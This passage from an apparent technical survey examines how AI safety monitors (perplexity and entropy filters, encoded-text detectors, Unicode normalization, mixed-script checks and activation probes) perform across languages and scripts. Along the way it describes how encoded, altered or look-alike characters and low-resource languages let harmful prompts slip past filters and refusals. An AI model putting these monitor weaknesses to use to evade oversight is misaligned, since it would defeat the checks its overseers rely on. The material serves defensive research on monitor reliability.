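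A live monitor can't use total surprisal in this way, because it has no parallel text, such as an English version of the message, to compare against. Total surprisal grows with message length, so a threshold on it would mostly flag long messages. Translating each message into English first might not help, since a translation model could tidy up or drop the strange strings the filter is supposed to find. One message is also too little text, since rankings in the German comparison were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and stabilized only at around 500. However, developers can use parallel text in advance to measure how a filter's normal scores differ between languages.

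### Bits per byte is not neutral either

Researchers often use bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers, as in the Nepali experiment described earlier, but the measure still depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, split it into two factors:

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

An untrained model that gives every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability uses 15.6 bits per token. If an average English token covers four bytes, that is 3.9 bits per byte. With GPT-2's tokenizer, Hindi tokens cover only 1.7 bytes on average, so the result for Hindi is 9.2 bits per byte. The model has learned nothing about either language, and its perplexity per token is 50,000 for both.

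So fragmentation raises bits per byte in an untrained model, but the fragmented text in the invented example had the lower value because a trained model can predict many of the fragments. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, found that fragmentation can go with either higher or lower bits per byte in real models. On the 31 languages in the training data, more fragmentation went with slightly higher bits per byte. But when the test also included languages outside the training data, a tokenizer built from six high-resource languages had lower average bits per byte than one built from a balanced mixture of 30. *TokEval* attributes this to the untrained languages falling back to short, frequent byte-level pieces. Replacing perplexity with bits per byte would therefore change a filter's dependence on script without removing it.

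### Tests of fixed thresholds

No published study appears to have measured how often a perplexity filter whose threshold was set on English text flags ordinary prompts in other scripts. The closest evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text, which also use token probabilities but generally flag text that is unusually predictable.

*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) applied one such detector to eight languages with a single threshold, using 6,000 human-written and 6,000 machine-written texts in each language. The detector caught 22.6% of the machine-written texts in Arabic and 21.0% in Russian, the lowest shares among the eight languages. These two languages also had the lowest AUROC, so a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the low detection rates.

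Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh, which is written in Cyrillic but officially moving to a Latin-based alphabet. When each threshold was set on human-written Kazakh text to allow 1% false positives, the detectors based on token probabilities stayed close to the 1% target on new human-written passages, with false-positive rates between 0.6% and 1.4%. Their ability to find machine-written text varied greatly with the model that supplied the probabilities. Binoculars, a method that compares the scores of two related models, had an AUROC of 0.93 with a pair of Gemma models and 0.51 with a pair of Qwen3 models.

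In one of the study's comparisons, further training a multilingual model on Kazakh, without changing its tokenizer or architecture, raised another detector's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.85. Knowledge of the language therefore matters even when the tokens stay the same, although the gain was modest.

Ozaman also used a program to convert human-written and machine-written passages into the 2021 Latin alphabet. Without a step to handle the script, none of the thresholds set on Cyrillic text still worked on the converted passages. This is close to the missing test, since the language and wording stayed the same. But these detectors look for signs of machine authorship, so the result doesn't show how often a filter for adversarial prompts would fail.

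Developers who filter web pages for training data stopped using a single perplexity threshold for all languages years ago. *CCNet* (2019) used a separate language model and threshold for each language because the scores had very different distributions. *CCNet* suggested that these differences came from the amount of training text rather than a lack of good writing in some languages (534 million for the English model and 12 million for the Gujarati one).

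Thresholds set separately for each language still need checking by hand. To filter synthetic text in Indian languages, *BhashaKritika* (2025) set each language's threshold at the 80th percentile of scores on clean text, which rejects a fifth of that text. After inspecting the results, the developers raised the threshold for languages where the filter was rejecting good writing.

### Entropy and confidence

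Some monitors check a model's uncertainty while it writes an answer. Surprisal depends on the token that actually appears, while entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before choosing one. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero if the model is certain and 0.69 nats if two tokens are equally likely. A monitor can average the entropy over an answer and send uncertain answers to a person or a stronger model.

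Averaging doesn't make the score independent of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found that perplexity and average entropy generally fell as answers got longer in translation, summarization and school mathematics. The paper corrects for this by fitting a straight line that predicts uncertainty from the number of tokens, then subtracting the prediction from each score. In summarization and mathematics, where length is also related to quality, it adds a term to preserve that relationship.

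A language that needs more tokens for the same answer could have an artificially low uncertainty for the same reason. The study doesn't test this, because all its translations were into English. The correction might also not transfer to such a language. A 200-token answer in Telugu contains much less information than a 200-token answer in English, but a line fitted to English would correct both by the same amount.

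Confidence scores are fairly weak monitors even apart from differences in script. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested how well models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on a multilingual exam. Averaged over languages, the AUROC was 0.71 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.64 for Mistral. A single confidence threshold can also have very different effects across languages, as in the earlier example of gpt-6-luna in English and Javanese.

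### Hallucination detectors in Bengali and Urdu

A hallucination detector estimates whether a model's answer is false. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested three methods on four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They use token probabilities to different degrees:

- The first trains a small classifier on the model's activations or on its attention scores, which record how strongly each token draws on the others.
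- SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and checks how consistent the original answer is with them. Its score uses probabilities estimated from the wording of the samples.
- Semantic entropy also samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and adds up the model's probabilities within each group. The entropy over the groups is high when the answers disagree.

None of the three is a plain token-entropy monitor. Classifiers that use the model's internal state gave the best results, and the table shows the version that uses activations. Datta and colleagues trained and tested a separate classifier in each language. The figures are average changes relative to English.

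| Task | Model accuracy, Bengali | Detector AUROC, Bengali | Model accuracy, Urdu | Detector AUROC, Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | −64% | −6% | −66% | −11% |
| Countries | −64% | −2% | −65% | −6% |
| Official languages | −62% | −1% | −53% | +4% |
| Science exam | −31% | −18% | not tested | not tested |
| Humanities exam | −36% | −22% | not tested | not tested |

For capitals and countries, the detector's AUROC typically fell by 5% to 10% in individual models, while the accuracy of the answers fell by 45% to 90%. The gap was smaller on the exams, where the detector's AUROC fell by about a fifth in Bengali.

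Comparing percentage drops in accuracy and AUROC makes the detector look somewhat more robust than it is, because accuracy can fall to zero but a detector is already useless at an AUROC of 0.5. For capitals, an 11% drop in Urdu takes the AUROC from 0.79 to about 0.70, a loss of 30% of the detector's advantage over chance. Labeling errors may have the opposite effect, because they tend to lower a detector's measured AUROC. The rule that marked answers as right or wrong agreed with human judges in more than 95% of English cases but only about 88% of cases in the other languages.

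The study also measured entropy, which averaged 0.325 in English and 1.762 in Urdu when a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model answered the questions about capitals. Datta and colleagues suggest that a less familiar set of tokens spreads the model's probability more widely. An entropy monitor with a threshold of 1 would pass a typical English answer and flag a typical Urdu one. Many of those flags would be correct, since the model's accuracy fell from 80% in English to about 29% in Urdu. But the averages don't show whether entropy was higher for wrong Urdu answers than for right ones.

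The classifiers' stability depended on training examples in each language. When Datta and colleagues trained the attention-based version on English alone, its AUROC on the three factual tasks fell by 25% to 38% in Bengali and Urdu, to averages between about 0.52 and 0.62. The lower end of that range is close to chance. Training on all five languages together restored most of the loss.

*Shared Doubt* (2026) reports more encouraging results on transfer. A probe trained on one language to predict whether a model's answers were correct outperformed several kinds of existing method on unseen languages in other scripts. The two findings are compatible, because a detector can lose much of its accuracy in a new language and still beat the alternatives.

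## Altered characters and filters that count tokens

Changing or encoding the characters of a message can make a filter read it differently from the model behind it. Developers can check messages for signs of alteration, or convert them all to a standard form before filtering. Both defences can mishandle ordinary writing, mostly in languages other than English.

### Characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a filter that needs only a tokenizer. The filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is low. Encoded text contains few common strings, so the tokenizer breaks it into short tokens.

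One example in the paper is 613 characters long. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the plain English version into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The encoded version has the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the plain version and flags the encoded one. The check adds almost no computation, because the system has to tokenize every prompt anyway. In a comparison on three small models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones, but perplexity combined with characters per token did.

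To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each one in five ways, which gave about 120,000 prompts in total. They chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Plain prompts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
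| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy for each encoding. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings, probably because the filter caught nearly all the encoded prompts and wrongly flagged the same few plain ones each time. Plain prompts were half of each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of them.

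That false-positive rate matters more in use than in the test, where five out of six prompts were encoded. If 100 prompts in a million are encoded, a rate of 0.8% produces about 8,000 false alarms. The rate could also be higher on more varied English, because nearly 60% of the plain prompts come from two narrow collections, one about the video game Dota 2 and one about a globe-shaped display for science museums. Some tokenizers give every digit its own token, so a harmless list of numbers could fall below the threshold.

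### Ordinary text that looks encoded

The filter performs much worse when the test includes Chinese and Arabic. Ordinary text in both languages has few characters per token, so a threshold set on English can't reliably tell it from encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan show this in a plot but give no false-positive rates.

Figures from earlier sections suggest that the problem extends to other scripts and depends on the tokenizer. Qwen3's tokenizer splits Tamil, Telugu, Bengali and Nepali almost character by character, so ordinary text in these languages has little more than one character per token, far below the threshold of 2.69. Gubler's figure for Thai with Gemma 3 works out to 2.7 characters per token, just under the threshold of 2.81. Hindi has 3.1 or more with Gemma 3, so it would usually pass.

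Chinese words are also short, mostly one or two characters, so even a tokenizer with a token for every word would average too few characters per token to reach the threshold. Better tokenizers could reduce false alarms in Tamil but would help much less in Chinese.

As a remedy, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer. It decodes each token separately, adds up the lengths of the results and divides the sum by the length of the original text:

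ratio = (sum of the lengths of the separately decoded tokens) / (length of the text)

English tokens decode to the characters they came from, so the ratio of decoded to original characters is 1. The Chinese greeting 你好吗 ("how are you?") has three characters, but GPT-2 needs six tokens for it, some of which hold only part of a character. Each token decodes to at least one character, often a placeholder, so the ratio is at least 6/3 = 2. In the paper's data, only Chinese and Arabic had ratios above 1, so an operator can recognize such text and avoid treating it as encoded English.

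They did not test altered text within Chinese or Arabic, because they knew of no solid evidence that such attacks succeed. If an operator exempts every prompt with a ratio above 1, Chinese and Arabic writers get fewer false alarms, but the filter no longer checks their prompts. A separate threshold for each script would not necessarily solve this. Ordinary Tamil in Qwen3 is already near one character per token, so altered Tamil has little room to score lower, and the filter would struggle to tell the two apart.

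The second check also doesn't help with romanized text, which has a ratio of 1, like English. Qwen's tokenizer uses about 3.00 tokens per word for romanized Nepali, so the words would have to average more than seven letters, plus a space, to stay above 2.69 characters per token. They are probably shorter, and if so, the combined filter would treat an ordinary romanized message as encoded English.

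Zychlinski and Kainan look for encoded passages inside longer messages by applying the same test to a sliding window of five tokens. With Qwen3's tokenizer, a Tamil name in an English message could fill the window and trigger the filter. They also suggest using the filter to clean training data. Without the second check, this could remove ordinary text in the languages that already have the least training data.

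### Unicode normalization

Unicode can encode some characters in more than one way. The letter Ç, for example, can be a single code point or a C followed by a combining cedilla. The two forms look the same, but a tokenizer may split them differently. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard forms that remove such differences.

Normalization Form C (NFC) generally combines a letter and its mark into one code point if a combined one exists. This is safe for most text, and the World Wide Web Consortium recommends it for all web content, but it can change the tokens. For a few letters, including the Bengali য়, NFC instead replaces one code point with two, which doubles the length from three bytes to six. A monitor should therefore receive text in the same form its developers used in training.

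Normalization Form KC (NFKC) also replaces characters that Unicode treats as variants of others. It turns a circled 1 into an ordinary 1, the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i", and the wide Latin letters found in some East Asian text into normal ones.

Normalizing text before tokenizing it can help a model a great deal. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers, then tested them on easy questions in standard and altered text. Decorative Unicode characters reduced accuracy by 51% to 61% for 13 of the models, relative to each model's score on the standard questions. The other model lost only 11%. It used the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model, and that tokenizer applies NFKC normalization first. A guard model might benefit in the same way, though the study tested general knowledge,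 not harm detection.

NFKC also removes some differences that carry meaning. For example, it turns 10⁹ into 109. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" and compares it to converting everything to lower case. None of the normalization forms changes basic English letters, digits or punctuation, so a developer who tests only on plain English won't notice any damage.

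NFKC also leaves most look-alikes from other scripts unchanged. The Cyrillic "а" looks like the Latin "a" but is a separate letter, not a variant. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of watermarks made from look-alike and invisible characters, measured this across 40 language varieties in 24 scripts. NFKC removed 96% of the variant pairs but kept 93% of the pairs that cross scripts.

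### Tables of look-alike characters

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) addresses these cases with a table that maps each look-alike to a representative character. For example, it maps the Cyrillic "с" to the Latin "c". To compare two strings, a program takes each string, separates letters from their marks, deletes invisible characters, replaces the remaining characters with their representatives and separates the marks again. The result is the string's skeleton, and two strings count as look-alikes if their skeletons match. Text that runs from right to left needs an extra step.

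The procedure is for comparing short identifiers such as domain names, where a false match does limited harm. A filter that replaced every message with its skeleton would damage ordinary text. The Russian word сор ("litter") would become the English word "cop", and the rest of the sentence would mix Latin and Cyrillic letters. In English text, the digit 1 would become a lowercase L. The Bengali digit for four, ৪, looks like an 8, so matching digits by shape can change a number. The Unicode Consortium says developers should not use the table to normalize text.

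The table is also sparse for Indic and East Asian scripts, according to Nemecek and colleagues, and the Unicode Consortium says that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention. For example, Tamil writers can correctly spell the honorific "shri" with either of two letters, and the two spellings look identical on some common platforms. The table doesn't match them, so a monitor could receive different tokens, and possibly give different scores, for what the writer sees as the same word.

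Combining the skeleton with NFKC-style replacement and standardized spaces is a much more thorough defence. When Nemecek and colleagues did this, their detector could no longer find the hidden watermark in any of the 40 language varieties. But the cleaned text is no longer normal Russian, Persian or Khmer, so it is safer to keep the original message for the monitor and use the cleaned copy only for comparison. The Unicode Consortium likewise treats a match in its data as one factor among several when deciding whether to warn a user.

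### Invisible characters in correct spelling

Deleting invisible characters can damage text in several languages. The zero-width non-joiner stops software from connecting two letters it would otherwise join, and the zero-width joiner can mark letters to be shown in a combined form. In one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, a Persian word means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without a non-joiner, and "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala needs a joiner to look right. In a 2016 discussion of web standards, the software engineer Behdad Esfahbod wrote that removing the non-joiner makes countless Persian words illegible.

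These invisible characters are common in ordinary text. Nemecek and colleagues counted 1,739 non-joiners in 1,012 Persian sentences, or about 1.7 per sentence. At least one of the four invisible characters they studied appeared in 22 of their 40 language varieties. Khmer has no ordinary spaces between words, but writers can mark word breaks with a zero-width space. A filter that flags every invisible character would flag much normal Persian and Khmer writing, and one that deletes them would remove word breaks from Khmer.

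The Unicode Consortium already has a more selective rule for identifiers. It recommends that systems which accept joiners allow them only in certain contexts, such as between two Arabic letters that would otherwise connect, or after the sign that suppresses a vowel in an Indic script. A text filter could keep joiners in those positions and examine the others. In Tamil, the rule still allows many sequences where the joiner has no visible effect, and Khmer's zero-width spaces would need their own exception.

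Unusual spaces can also come from the model that a monitor protects. In April 2025, the education company Rumi reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were inserting narrow no-break spaces in long answers, as Nemecek and colleagues recount. Some people thought the spaces were a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. An output monitor that treated such spaces as a sign of tampering would have flagged harmless answers.

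### Mixed-script checks

A mixed-script check looks for text that combines writing systems, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. The Unicode Consortium's method assigns each character a set of scripts it can belong to, and a string is mixed if no script is in every character's set. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, and the method treats established combinations of scripts, such as those used in Japanese, as single writing systems.

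The standard defines several levels of strictness. Single Script requires a string to pass the basic test. Highly Restrictive also allows Latin letters together with Chinese, Japanese or Korean writing. Moderately Restrictive also allows Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek, which share many letter shapes with Latin. The table applies the script rules to the phrase "my iPhone" in four languages, ignoring spaces, which identifiers don't normally contain.

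| Language | Phrase | Single Script | Highly Restrictive | Moderately Restrictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 我的iPhone | passes | passes | passes |
| Japanese | 私のiPhone | flagged | passes | passes |
| Hindi | मेरा iPhone | flagged | flagged | passes |
| Russian | мой iPhone | flagged | flagged | flagged |

The same harmless phrase passes every level in Chinese but fails these three in Russian. A Hindi speaker who mixes English words in Latin letters into Devanagari sentences would constantly trigger the two stricter levels. Fully romanized Hindi passes every level shown because all its letters are Latin.

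Checking each word separately avoids most of these false alarms, since "мой" and "iPhone" each use one script. Nemecek and colleagues checked every run of characters between spaces and found no mixed words in unaltered English. But their sentences are clean translations, so this result is weak evidence about informal code-mixed messages. Russian "PDF-файл" ("PDF file") mixes scripts within a single word, as does Bengali "class-এ" ("in class"), which adds a Bengali ending to an English word. In Thai, a run of characters between spaces can be a whole clause, and a single English brand name in it triggers the check.

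### Typing errors

Most altered text comes from people who mistype. The *TokSuite* experiment, which tested 14 models, provides some evidence of how much this matters in different languages. Native speakers edited the questions in English, Chinese, Persian, Italian and Turkish to reproduce realistic variations, and the table shows the average relative loss of accuracy.

| Variation | English | Other four languages |
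|---|---|---|
| Noise, such as typos, spacing errors and scanning errors | 15% | 21% |
| Spelling and grammar errors | 11% | 8% |
| Foreign keyboards and romanization | not tested | 31% |
| Accents and optional vowel marks | not tested | 44% |

Noise did more damage in the four other languages than in English, but spelling and grammar errors did slightly less. Two of those four languages use Latin script, so the averages don't isolate the effect of script. The 44% loss is striking because some of the altered text was still correct Persian, which can be written with or without short vowel marks.

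Altıntaş and colleagues explain the damage from noise with a Turkish example. If the space in "gün sayısı" ("day count") moves by one letter, Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces the pieces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The last two are real Turkish words, "moon" and "heat", unrelated to the original meaning. Outside English, noise reduced accuracy by 18% to 25%, depending on the tokenizer. Larger models lost only slightly less. With Llama 3.2's tokenizer, the average loss over all variations was 26% for models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters and 22% for one with 7 billion.

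These percentages come from general language models answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure a guard model's miss rate. A test for guards would need errors that people make in each script. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026), a study of models that detect events in Bangla text, simulates such errors with rules based on how people type Bangla on an English keyboard. The rules cover slips between neighboring keys, confusion between letters that sound alike, and mistakes in the signs that join consonants. The study changes a growing share of the words while keeping the original labels. Applying the same procedure to harmful and harmless Bangla prompts would show how quickly a guard's miss rate and false-positive rate rise with ordinary typing errors.

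## Probes that read a model's internal activations

Developers often train probes on prompts in English, or in a few languages with plenty of data, and hope the probes also work in other languages. Studies from 2026 have conflicting results, largely because they tested probes on different kinds of harmless prompts.

### How a probe computes its score

A basic probe works in four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the language model.
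2. Take the activation at the last token of one chosen layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this is a list of about 3,600 numbers.
3. Multiply each number by a weight and add up the products.
4. Flag the prompt if the sum is above a threshold.

The quickest way to get the weights is to compare two averages. Let h(x) be the activation for prompt x, μ_H the average activation over a set of harmful prompts and μ_N the average over a set of harmless ones. The difference-of-means direction is

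v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

and the score is s(x) = h(x) · v. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 6) for harmful prompts and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and the average harmless one scores 2.8. With a threshold halfway between, at 5.3, the probe flags a prompt with the activation (4, 5), which scores 6.4. If a translation of the same prompt has the activation (3, 3), it scores 4.2 and the probe misses it.

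A logistic probe learns its weights from individual examples instead of averages. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h(x) + b)))

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe can then give little weight to numbers that vary for reasons unrelated to harm. But with a few hundred examples and thousands of weights, many different sets of weights fit the training prompts perfectly. Developers therefore add a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.

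Both kinds of probe measure movement along a single direction. If translating a text changes the activation only at right angles to the probe's weights, the score stays the same.

### Fragmentation and the last token

Language models process text from left to right, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. In a chat model, the last token is usually a formatting token that follows the user's text and is the same whatever language the user writes in. The model's layers have to carry information about harm from the user's words to that token.

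Balani and Panda suggest that fragmentation may weaken the signal before it reaches the probe. One possible reason is that the model has to assemble the pieces of a word before it can work out what the request means. A word in eight pieces might need more layers than a word in one, so a probe at a fixed layer could read the activation too early. Balani and Panda did not test this hypothesis, but they propose retraining tokenizers for Telugu, Amharic and Swahili and checking whether the probes improve. Ghosh and Jyothi found that segmenting the same text differently changes the last token's activation, which makes the idea plausible, but their experiment did not involve harmful prompts.

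A probe that reads only the last token can miss harmful prompts even without fragmentation. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that when a probe misses a manipulative prompt at the last token, signs of harm often appear at earlier tokens. Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token caught every manipulative prompt, but it also flagged every prompt from XSTest, a test set known for harmless questions that contain alarming words.

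A probe can also average the activations over all tokens, but this gives more weight to words that are split into many tokens. In a message with ten English words and five Nepali ones, about 72% of the tokens from Qwen2.5's tokenizer belong to the Nepali words, so they would account for most of the average even if the harmful request were in English.

### Lower scores in low-resource languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used a probe to tell these cases apart. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web text.

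The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in the six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They still answered most harmless requests in the low-resource languages, refusing 9.8%.

Script doesn't explain this gap. The models refused an average of 46% of harmful requests in Swahili and Yoruba, which use Latin letters, and 43% in the four with other scripts. They refused 89% in Russian, which uses Cyrillic.

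Aziz and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means direction from the high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in the rest, so the models usually did represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so a threshold set on high-resource languages would miss more of them.

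This looks mostly like a score shift, but an AUROC of 0.85 also leaves considerable overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 catches 43% of harmful prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 90%.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

To correct the shift, Aziz and colleagues kept the direction fixed and chose a new threshold for each low-resource language. Setting the threshold with one or two harmful and harmless examples in the language often improved the probe's F1 score. With so few examples, this usually worked better than computing a new direction, because a direction requires estimating thousands of numbers instead of one.

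These results are averages over ten random draws of examples. An operator would make only one draw, and couldn't tell from two harmless messages whether the false-positive rate is 1% or 10%.

The researchers also trained a slightly larger classifier that combines ten directions, and added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to its training data. In Amharic, the classifier recognized 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen2.5, while Qwen2.5 itself refused only 4.4% of them. A monitor could use that internal signal even when the model does not refuse.

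When this classifier flagged a prompt, the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations to encourage a refusal. Otherwise, they removed it. Across the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.8% to 12.7%. Llama improved only with the local examples, which widened the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 to 41.5 percentage points. Without them, the gap shrank to 19.0 points.

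Examples from one low-resource language sometimes helped in another. For Gemma, classifiers calibrated on one language had an average F1 of 0.912 in the same language and 0.908 in the others. For Llama, the figures were 0.804 and 0.628. Aziz and colleagues found no stable pattern by script or language family, but six languages are too few to rule one out.

### Hard negatives

The harmless prompts in that study came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They look quite unlike the harmful prompts, so a probe can separate the two groups by style or topic. Balani and Panda built a similar set and found that prompt length alone separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.69.

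XSTest contains hard negatives, such as the harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?", which it pairs with "How can I kill a person?" Length barely distinguishes the harmful questions from the harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.53.

Balani and Panda trained separate logistic probes on English prompts with easy and hard negatives. They then tested each probe on machine translations into nine languages. The table shows the AUROC in Qwen2.5 and the hard-negative result for Aya Expanse.

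| Language (script) | Qwen2.5, easy negatives | Qwen2.5, hard negatives | Aya Expanse, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Spanish (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese (Latin) | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin (Chinese) | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| Arabic (Arabic) | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
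| Telugu (Telugu) | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili (Latin) | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic (Ge'ez) | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The English-trained probe worked almost perfectly in every language tested when the negatives were easy. With hard negatives, it still worked well in French but was close to chance in Amharic. If the scores are again normally distributed with equal spreads, the Qwen2.5 probe would catch about 97% of harmful prompts in French at a 5% false-positive rate, 31% in Telugu and 8% in Amharic. A new threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change how the probe ranks the prompts.

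The probes did about as badly in Swahili as in Telugu, even though Swahili uses the same alphabet as English. Their performance dropped little in Mandarin and Arabic, which use different scripts. These results correspond more closely to the amount of training data in each language than to its script.

The two studies are compatible. Both tested Qwen2.5 on Swahili and Amharic and found that probes separate blunt harmful requests from everyday instructions. The hard negatives show that this separation can depend on cues other than harm. A probe with a reset threshold might still be a useful first filter for ordinary traffic in Amharic, but it would be much less reliable on harmless questions about drugs, weapons or violence.

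### Problems with the hard-negative test

Balani and Panda describe the 200 XSTest contrast prompts in their test set as safe requests but label them harmful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, quotes XSTest's description, which lists 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The count of 200 matches the unsafe prompts, so Balani and Panda's labels are probably right and their description wrong. Balani and Panda also say the AUROC with easy negatives is above 0.98 in every language, but in Amharic it was 0.977 with Qwen2.5 and 0.912 with Aya Expanse.

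A more serious weakness is that the test prompts in other languages were translations of the English prompts, all 450 of which were used to train the probe. A probe with far more weights than training examples can partly memorize those examples. The memorized answers could carry over to French, where the model's activations are probably close to those for English, but they might not carry over to Amharic. Some of the drop could therefore occur because the model matches some translations less closely to their English originals, not because it represents harm less well in those languages.

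The English score may be too high as well. Balani and Panda split the English prompts at random, so prompts of the same type could appear in both the training and test sets. Tsatsos held out whole types of prompt and got an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93 on XSTest, though using different models and averaging over the last eight tokens.

### Translation quality and token counts

Bad translations could also produce the drop, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences and gives 100 for a perfect match. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but when hard negatives replaced easy ones, the AUROC in Qwen2.5 fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

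Across all nine languages, lower chrF was correlated with larger drops (−0.75 for Qwen2.5). Without Amharic, which had by far the lowest chrF, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant. A language's resource level still predicted the drop after controlling for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.70 in both models.

This is reasonable evidence that poor translation isn't the only cause, but back-translation can miss the errors that matter most here. If a program translates "kill a Python process" with the word for killing a living thing, a second program may still translate it back into the original English. The chrF score would be high, but a Telugu speaker would read something stranger and perhaps more alarming than the original. Many of XSTest's harmless prompts are especially prone to this problem because they depend on double meanings or figures of speech.

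Balani and Panda next compared the drops with fertility. The correlation was 0.59 for Qwen2.5 and 0.72 for Aya Expanse, and only the second was statistically significant. They then included fertility, resource level and chrF in the same analysis:

| Partial correlation with the drop | Qwen2.5 | Aya Expanse |
|---|---|---|
| Resource level, controlling for chrF | 0.70 (p = 0.04) | 0.71 (p = 0.03) |
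| Resource level, controlling for chrF and fertility | 0.28 (p = 0.47) | 0.42 (p = 0.26) |
| Fertility, controlling for chrF and resource level | 0.56 (p = 0.12) | 0.55 (p = 0.13) |

Neither fertility nor resource level is significant once all three factors are included. Fertility still has the larger correlation in both models, so the result isn't evidence against it. Nine languages are too few to separate two factors that tend to vary together.

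High fertility may contribute to the drop in AUROC, but it can't be the whole cause. Hindi is the clearest exception. The paper ranks Amharic second in fertility on both tokenizers, but by its own figures Hindi is slightly higher on Qwen2.5. Yet the AUROC fell by only 0.069 in Hindi, compared with 0.416 in Amharic. Swahili also fits poorly, since its AUROC fell as much as that of Telugu, the language with the highest fertility in the test.

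### When the English direction does not match

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in three open models and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion than Aziz and colleagues did. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also rewrote the prompts to fit local culture.

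For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They call the English result the refusal direction. If r_en is the English difference and r_ℓ the difference in another language, the share of the English signal that the other language keeps is

retained component = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 10% means that, along the English direction, the average harmful and safe prompts are a tenth as far apart as they are in English. For the corrected translations, the value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of language and model, and negative in six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

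A small retained component doesn't necessarily mean that a probe fails. The two averages may differ for reasons other than harm, as in this invented example with three numbers per activation:

- The first number measures harm. Harmful prompts are 3 units higher than safe ones in both languages.
- The second differs by 10 units in English, because the safe and harmful English prompts come from different sources.
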